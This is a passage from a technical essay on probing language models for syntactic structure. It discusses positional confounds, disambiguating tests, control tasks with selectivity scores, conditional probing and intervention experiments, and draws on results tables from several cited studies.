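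If 1% of the training sentences contradict the positional rule, a probe that follows that rule everywhere still reaches 99% training accuracy but scores 0% on the disambiguating test, while a probe that also fits the 1% scores 100%. Training length and the penalty on large weights can determine which probe results, with little change in training accuracy. Researchers should therefore keep these settings fixed when they compare layers or models, and report how many contradicting examples each layer or model needed for the probe to pass the test.

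### What a low score leaves open

A probe may follow the positional rule even when the representation also contains the structure. McCoy and colleagues (2018) found evidence of this when they trained linear classifiers on their networks' vectors for whole sentences. The classifiers identified the main auxiliary well even for types of network that nearly always moved the first auxiliary. They attribute these networks' behavior to misinterpreting the task rather than to an inability to find the main auxiliary.

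The strength of this evidence depends on which sentences the classifiers were given. Only about a quarter of the networks' training sentences had a relative clause on the subject. If the classifiers' sentences had the same mix, the classifiers could have been right on most of them just by identifying the first auxiliary.

Two other results don't have this weakness. In the 2020 study, a type of network that had moved the first auxiliary learned to move the main one, with 100% first-word accuracy, when the training data clearly supported one rule. In MSGS, models with little pretraining learned most of the linguistic features when there was no competing rule, but didn't use them when a surface feature also fitted the data.

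A second probe, trained on data that contradicts the positional rule, can therefore help to explain a low score:

| Ambiguous training | Unambiguous training | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The structural information is available and easier for the probe to use than the positional cue |
| Low | High | The information is available, but the positional cue is easier to use |
| Low | Low | This type of probe found no usable structural information |

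Both probes need the same test sentences, generated from trees that neither has seen, and the second training set needs its own positional audit.

The first two rows differ only in which feature is easier to extract. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* showed this for fine-tuned language models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes similar evidence from a 2020 experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, in which two image features predicted the label equally well. The trained models usually relied on the feature that a linear classifier could detect more easily before training. They sometimes relied on a less predictive feature when it was linearly related to the label and the more predictive one was not. A linear probe is likely to do the same, since it can use only linear relationships.

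The amount of training data may also change the result. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that learners trade off a feature's complexity against how well it predicts the labels, so the feature they prefer can change as the training set grows. It is worth training probes on datasets of several sizes, and from several random initializations, before attributing a preference to the language model.

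### Errors that fit neither rule

A learner may have adopted a rule other than the two that a disambiguating test compares. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training labels fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a structural rule (correct nesting). Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, some models followed the counting rule and others the structural one. A third group relied only on whether the first bracket was an opening one.

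That third rule gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples in the ordinary data, so the models in this group must have used it only on the new strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from an early stage of training. In a separate experiment with 79 models that formed English questions, they found only two groups, one for each of the expected rules.

Mueller and colleagues found a third rule in a much larger model. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM, Llama 2 and other models, all from 2023 or earlier, up to eight ambiguous examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. Most of the models did well on ordinary test sentences but varied widely on disambiguating ones. Models trained on more computer code tended to do better. Prompts that made the models describe a sentence's structure first often improved question formation on ordinary sentences, but not on disambiguating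 ones.

One version of GPT-3.5 made most of its errors by moving the affirmative auxiliary. In "my zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", "have" is both the first auxiliary and the affirmative one, so moving it by mistake fits either explanation. A generator can separate the two explanations by making the first auxiliary negative in half of the test sentences.

### Recent uses of the design

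*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) made the training data of language models themselves ambiguous by removing direct evidence for several structural rules. Transformers still scored above chance on tests of those rules after only 10 million words. Models that track only short word sequences did poorly even with 100 million words, and on some tests they scored well below chance. Such models are a useful baseline for a disambiguating test, because a high score from one would mean that the test doesn't require structure.

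Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, asked whether evidence for a structural rule in one language affects what a model learns in another. They used a parser to sort Wikipedia sentences by whether a noun phrase stood between the subject and its verb and by how deeply clauses were nested. They then removed the sentences that were informative about the structural rule, which left a corpus where "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" mostly gave the same result. They trained small models first on one language, with or without the informative sentences, and then on English without them. They tested the models on generated pairs of English sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

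| First language | Without informative sentences | With informative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The effect across languages was small and disappeared when the two languages shared no tokens. On a smaller set of natural sentence pairs, the informative German sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Filtering natural text this way would also suit probing, because it provides an ambiguous training set without the regularities of a generator. But the filter depends on the parser, and any informative sentences it misses remain in the corpus.

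Jayabahu's truth probes apply this design to frozen language models, since only the trials with an ally are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues' subject-noun experiment would need a change before it could be repeated on most current models, because they have a causal mask. The vector for "queen" is therefore identical in "the queen can sting" and "the queen bee can sting", although "queen" is the subject only in the first, so a probe that reads one noun at a time must give it the same output in both. A fairer test would use the vector of a later word, such as the auxiliary, to predict which noun is its subject.

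## Baselines and controls for the trained probe

A disambiguating test shows which of two rules a probe follows, but it covers only the rules the researcher thought to compare. Other checks keep the probe and change its input or labels to measure how well it could score without information about structure. The table lists these checks from least to most demanding, which is a sensible order to run them in.

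| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the input layer | Labels that follow from the word alone | Position and context |
| Word vectors plus position | Labels that follow from the word and its place | Neighbouring words |
| An untrained copy of the model | Information that the architecture passes on without any learning | Cues that training made easier to read |
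| Random labels for each word | A probe that can memorise words | Position |
| Random labels for each position | A probe that can memorise positions | Cues other than position |
| Conditional probing | Whether the representation adds anything to a chosen cue | Cues the researcher left out |

### The input layer

The first comparison uses vectors that the model has not yet combined with their context. In BERT, a researcher can train one probe on the word vector $t_i$ and another on the sum of $t_i$ and the position vector $p_i$. The difference between their scores shows how much position adds to what the probe can predict from the word alone. In the four-template corpus, if every noun is equally common in every slot, the first probe should reach 60% accuracy, the majority-class rate, and the second should reach 80%.

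A model with rotary encoding has no position vector at layer 0, so the researcher has to add the position to the probe's input. The safest input is a one-hot vector that encodes the combination of position and sentence length. A linear probe given position as a single number would be too weak a baseline.

Vector size can also distort the comparison. ELMo's word vectors have half as many dimensions as its contextual layers. When Kunz and Kuhlmann appended a copy of each word vector to itself, which adds no information, the word vectors outperformed ELMo's first contextual layer at predicting dependency labels with up to 2,048 training examples. With all the training data, the contextual layer led 85.7% to 72.9%. The amount of training data matters for BERT too. With 1,024 examples or fewer, probes for dependency labels did better on layer 0 than on layer 6. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore recommend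 plotting accuracy against training set size instead of reporting a single restricted probe.

### An untrained copy of the model

A network with random weights has learned no syntax, but it still mixes the vectors of neighbouring words and passes on their order. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. They used a linear probe to label parts of speech and a bilinear probe, which compares pairs of vectors, to identify the word each word depends on.

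| Representation | Parts of speech | Dependency links |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6% | 84.5% |

A part-of-speech probe scores 97% on the trained contextual layers, but it scores almost as high on a random network on top of good word vectors, so the 97% is not strong evidence that the trained layers encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang note that Zhang and Bowman saw the same effect in 2018, but found that the trained model did clearly better when the probe had less training data.

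On a rule-generated corpus, a probe on an untrained model can also pick up position. An untrained BERT has random position vectors, but each position has its own, so a linear probe can single out word 2. This is less certain for current models with a causal mask. Chi and colleagues showed that such a model encodes position before training, but in the spread of a vector's components rather than their average, and a linear probe may not be able to read that. It therefore makes sense to run a small nonlinear probe on the untrained model as well.

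If the untrained model scores nearly as well as the trained one, the corpus is too easy. A low score from the untrained model does not rule out a positional confound, because training can make both position and structure easier to decode. In the models that Haviv and colleagues trained without position encodings, positional information became clear only after several layers.

### Random labels for each word

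A powerful probe can learn a task by itself if the representation tells it which word it is looking at. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. For parts of speech, they draw a random tag $C(v)$ for each word $v$ in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often, and give the word that tag everywhere:

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)).$$

The control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it always counts as an adverb. For dependency links, the control task randomly gives each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, so its accuracy is limited by how many test words also occur in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real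 task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
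| Dependency links, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a point on parts of speech, and it could memorise random tags almost perfectly. It often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the representation did not contain. Dropout, a common regularisation method, did not reliably raise selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

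Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy is 0.6 points higher on ELMo's first contextual layer than on the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks do not detect a positional confound, because their labels depend on the word and not on its position. Suppose every sentence follows the template "the dog chased the cat", each noun appears equally often in both slots, and the probe must identify the subjects. A probe that uses only position scores 100% on this task but about 50% on the control task, where position is useless. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is about 50 points, the highest possible when half of the labels are "yes". On a template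 corpus, relying on position therefore raises a probe's selectivity.

Researchers still present control tasks as a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion doesn't follow if position predicts the property.

Others have criticised control tasks on different grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective, although the paper's other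 tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity. A probe that finds word 2 would also need few bits, so this measure doesn't solve the positional problem either.

### Random labels for each position

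The obvious adaptation is to assign the random labels by position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) does this for a different kind of probe, though Hewitt and Liang did not propose it. Mehrafarin and Konstas had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step on 25 tasks. They copied the internal state at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied state. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position in the reasoning.

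They trained the same type of probe on two sets of altered labels:

- In the origin control, every state at a given position gets the same random label. The probe can succeed only by working out the position.
- In the within-position control, they shuffle the real labels among the states at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but nothing else about a state predicts its label.

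| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position therefore explains little of these probes' results. The one failure, which is not visible in the averages, was the Qwen probe on a task about judging causes. It scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control and only 0.042 above its within-position control.

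Both controls can be used with generated sentences, with some changes. In the four-template corpus, if the labels are shuffled within each position, no probe can expect to exceed 80% accuracy on the resulting control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels would then have a selectivity of 15 points. But this shuffle also removes the link between label and sentence length. Shuffling within each combination of position and length raises the limit to 90% and lowers selectivity to 5 points, the same as the lift over the position-only baseline. The control provides information that the baseline doesn't, because its probe has to read position from the representation. If accuracy on the control task is well below 90%, the layer doesn't make position fully available to this kind of probe.

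The origin control works less well on short sentences. Mehrafarin and Konstas had well over a hundred positions per chain, so chance resemblances between random and real labels averaged out. The nouns in the four templates occupy only five positions. Two of these positions can be marked as subjects in ten ways, and the labelling that marks words 2 and 3 agrees with the real labels for eight of the ten nouns. The researcher should train a probe on each of the ten labellings and report the range of results.

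With a single template, every noun at word 2 is a subject, so shuffling labels within that position leaves them unchanged. The control labels are therefore identical to the real ones, and selectivity is zero regardless of what the model represents.

### Whether a baseline can isolate structure

Kunz and Kuhlmann raise a more basic objection to all such comparisons. Attributing a probe's lead to structure requires a baseline that matches the representation in everything except the structure, and no one knows how to build one. An untrained network comes closest, but Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a trained representation may differ from it in other useful ways. It may compress the surrounding words better, keep different ones, or contain features that help with the task but are unrelated to the structure. Until someone fully understands the representation, a lead over the baseline isn't enough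 to reject their context-only hypothesis.

I think the objection is right about general claims that a representation "contains syntax". It has less force against a narrower question, such as whether a probe's score exceeds what position allows. Position is known in a generated corpus, so the researcher can give it to the probe directly and needn't construct a representation without structure. Sentence length and the neighbouring words can be tested the same way, one cue at a time. Any score above these baselines is not explained by the cues tested, but it could still come from something other than structure.

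The number of cues one can list is also limited. In the four-template corpus, the part of speech two words to the left determines every label. Once the probe has that cue, the representation cannot improve its predictions, and the only remedy is a more varied corpus.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this idea of handing the cue to the probe into a measurement. Write $Y$ for the label, $R$ for the representation and $B$ for the baseline. For a chosen type of probe, such as linear ones, let $H(Y \mid R)$ be the lowest average loss in bits that any probe of that type can reach from $R$:

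$$H(Y \mid R) = \min_f \, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f_R(Y)\big],$$

where $f_R(Y)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. This is the entropy from the positional audit, except that it counts only information the probe can use. The usual comparison trains one probe on $R$ and another on $B$, and subtracts what each one gains:

$$\big[H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)\big] - \big[H(Y) - H(Y \mid B)\big] = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid R).$$

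This can be misleading if $R$ and $B$ contain different things. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only for words whose part of speech isn't obvious from the word itself. Such words are fairly rare, so the representation would lose to plain word vectors, although it contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Their solution is to give the second probe the baseline as well:

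$$I(R \to Y \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, R).$$

Two probes are enough to estimate it. The first receives $B$ followed by zeros, and the second receives $B$ followed by $R$, so their inputs are the same size. The estimate is the first probe's loss on test sentences minus the second's.

To apply this to position, let $B$ be the position of the noun. In the four-template corpus, the label has an entropy of 0.971 bits, which falls to 0.475 bits once the position is known. Suppose for simplicity that the probe with both inputs reaches a loss of 0.150 bits, an invented figure, whichever of the cues below it receives.

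| Content of $B$ | Loss from $B$ alone | Loss from $B$ and $R$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.971 | 0.150 | 0.821 |
| Position | 0.475 | 0.150 | 0.325 |
| Position with sentence length | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |

Of the naive gain of 0.821 bits, only 0.325 bits go beyond position, and only 0.050 go beyond position and length together, so the naive gain is weaker evidence that the representation encodes subjects than it appears. The 0.325 bits must all come from the nouns at words 3 and 5, because position settles the label everywhere else. Those nouns make up half of the total, so they gain about 0.65 bits each. Reporting the loss on these contested positions separately shows this directly.

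With a fully confounded corpus, the method has nothing to measure. If position determines the label, then $H(Y \mid B) = 0$. A probe with both inputs can always ignore $R$, so

$$0 \le H(Y \mid B, R) \le H(Y \mid B) = 0,$$

and the gain is zero whether the model encodes subjects perfectly or not at all. This is the case for a corpus built from templates 1 to 3, where position predicts every noun's label. A zero there tells us about the corpus and nothing about the model, so conditional probing can't replace better sentences.

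A positive gain can also be misleading, because $R$ may help only in combination with $B$. In the balanced corpus of actives and passives, the agent depends on noun order and voice together. Suppose a representation encodes only voice. If $B$ is noun order, a nonlinear probe can combine the two and gain a full bit, although the representation doesn't encode roles. A linear probe is the safer choice here because it can't compute this combination and would gain nothing.

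Hewitt and colleagues set $B$ to the word vectors from the input layer and used linear probes. Conditional probing showed that RoBERTa's later layers lose only the part-of-speech information already available from the word, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. The standard comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information as a whole fades in those layers. Conditioning also reduced the lead of ELMo's first contextual layer over its second, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for coarse parts of speech and from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for dependency labels. Conditioning on position could similarly change the results for layers where exact position fades, as it does from BERT's fourth layer onward.

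### Fitting syntax and position together

Instead of giving position to the probe, one can look for where the model stores it. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, modified Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for this purpose. Any matrix $B$ in that probe (here a matrix again, not a baseline) factors into $U D V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations and $D$ only stretches or shrinks each axis. A rotation doesn't change distances, so $U$ drops out:

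$$\lVert B(h_u - h_v)\rVert^2 = \lVert d \odot V^\top (h_u - h_v)\rVert^2.$$

The probe rotates the vectors with $V^\top$ and then multiplies each dimension by a number from the list $d$. Several tasks can share one rotation, each with its own list. If a task's number for a dimension is close to zero, the task doesn't use that dimension, so one can count how many dimensions two tasks share.

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained such probes on BERT-large to predict distances in the dependency tree, in a hierarchy of word meanings, between positions in the sentence, and in random trees. For each, they also predicted depth, which for position means the word's place in the sentence. The modified probe was about as accurate on syntax as the original. The random trees serve as a control task, on which the modified probe memorised slightly less. Its rank correlation with random distances on training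 data was 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the original.

At layer 16, one of the best for syntax, the tasks used these dimensions out of 1,024:

| Task | Dimensions used | Shared with dependency distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 126 | – |
| Distance between positions | 70 | 23 |
| Place in the sentence | 14 | 9 |
| Distance between word meanings | 131 | 0 |

Syntax is separate from word meaning but overlaps with position. The researchers say this overlap exists because one can often infer dependency links from the relative positions of words.

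Removing positional information before probing for syntax risks removing syntactic information too, since deleting the 70 dimensions for distance between positions would also delete 23 of the 126 for dependency distance. This count doesn't show how much accuracy the probe would lose, because some dimensions matter far more than others. In a separate experiment, a single dimension predicted a word's depth in the dependency tree with a correlation of 0.822. The shared dimensions might contain structure, or positional information that the syntax probe was using, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

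Removing the positional direction can do much more damage if the corpus used to find it is unbalanced. In the earlier example, a vector $(a z_p, c z_s)$ has a positional and a structural feature. If the two labels always agree, as they do with a single template, a probe for position learns the direction $(a, c)$. Every vector in the corpus lies along that direction, so removing it also deletes the structural feature. In a balanced corpus, the two labels are independent, so the probe learns $(1, 0)$, and removing that direction leaves the structural feature intact. Researchers should therefore find the positional direction on balanced sentences before removing it from any others.

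### Holding distance constant

A careful choice of sentences can make some of these controls unnecessary. The finding that a structural probe places a subject and its verb closer together in finite clauses, from *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (May 2026), rests on three kinds of question:

| Type of embedded clause | Example | Words between subject and verb | Distance assigned by the probe |
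|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | what did she see him eat | 0 | Baseline |
| Finite | what did she think he ate | 0 | Shorter |
| Infinitival | what did she expect him to eat | 1 | Longer |

The bare and finite examples both have six words, with the embedded subject at word 5 and the verb at word 6, so distance, absolute position, order and length can't explain the difference. The difference appeared at more than half of the layers in each of the 13 models and was typically 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3.

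The infinitival result is weaker evidence, since "to" separates the two words and a probe that relied on linear distance would also place them farther apart. The study's test with a constant main verb, which compares "expect he ate" with "expect him to eat", rules out the meaning of the main verb as an explanation, but not linear distance. The finite clause also differs from the bare one in word form, because "he" agrees with a verb in the past tense.

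To address these objections, the researchers changed the model's internal state while keeping the words and their positions the same. As the model processed "what did she expect him to eat", they replaced its vector for "expect" at an early layer with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matching sentence. If the probe tracks clause structure, this swap should bring the embedded subject and verb closer together and move "what" further from the subject, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. In Qwen3-4B, the subject and verb moved 0.35 further apart when they should have moved closer, and the researchers suggest that this model's original result may depend more on surface cues or length.

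### Encoding and use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the representation contains the information, and the model may not use it. The experiment on embedded clauses showed that changing one vector affects other vectors, but did not show that the change affects the model's output.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal and colleagues, compared probe scores with grammatical performance in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The structural probe's scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the models' accuracy on BLiMP, and the relationship was not statistically significant. A probe that identifies the word each word depends on generally scored higher than the others, but its scores had no relationship with behaviour.

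The one exception, the agreement of words like "themselves", may be an accident. The researchers also trained a control probe, designed to involve no syntax, to recover similarities in meaning between words with the same part of speech. Its scores significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. Because a probe without syntax can also predict a grammatical skill, a single correlation for a syntax probe is weak evidence.

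They then used four difficult sets of sentence pairs to check whether the structural probe had found the most important link in each sentence, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, we would expect 50%.

This doesn't prove that models ignore syntax. They may rely on information that these probes don't detect, and a correlation across models is a coarse measure when most of them do well on the benchmark. The probes' scores may also be partly misleading, because average tree scores mostly reflect short links, as Vigneaux and colleagues showed. Recovering those links is weak evidence that a model can handle a distant subject.

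An intervention is more direct. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on an arithmetic task where the correct method is known. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model has to find the digit

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests computing $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2 = 1.00$) and the quotient $N/B^D$ nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.96$). A linear model given only the three input numbers reached $R^2$ values of 0.25 and 0.50, respectively, so this simplest baseline did not explain the probes' results.

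The comparison with untrained networks was less favorable, because some of these quantities were nearly as easy to recover from networks with random weights as from trained ones. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained networks' score and a perfect score.

Darade and Thorat next tested what information attention passes from the token for $D$ to the answer tokens by replacing it with information from another problem. If this route carried the quotient, changing any of the three numbers should affect the answer.

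| Number that differs in the other problem | Original answer | The other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

Only $D$ mattered. A probe could find the quotient, but the model did not pass it along this route to produce its answer. Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the route they tested, since the model may still compute something similar later, at the answer tokens. The models were also tiny and trained only on this task.

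A similar test could work for agents and patients. "The dog was chasing only the cat" and "the dog was chased by the cat" both have "cat" as the seventh word, but "cat" is the patient in the first and the agent in the second. A researcher could copy the vector for "cat" from the second sentence into the first and ask the model who did the chasing. If the answer changed from the dog to the cat, the model would be using something in that vector other than the word and its position. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model could still work out the roles from the other words.
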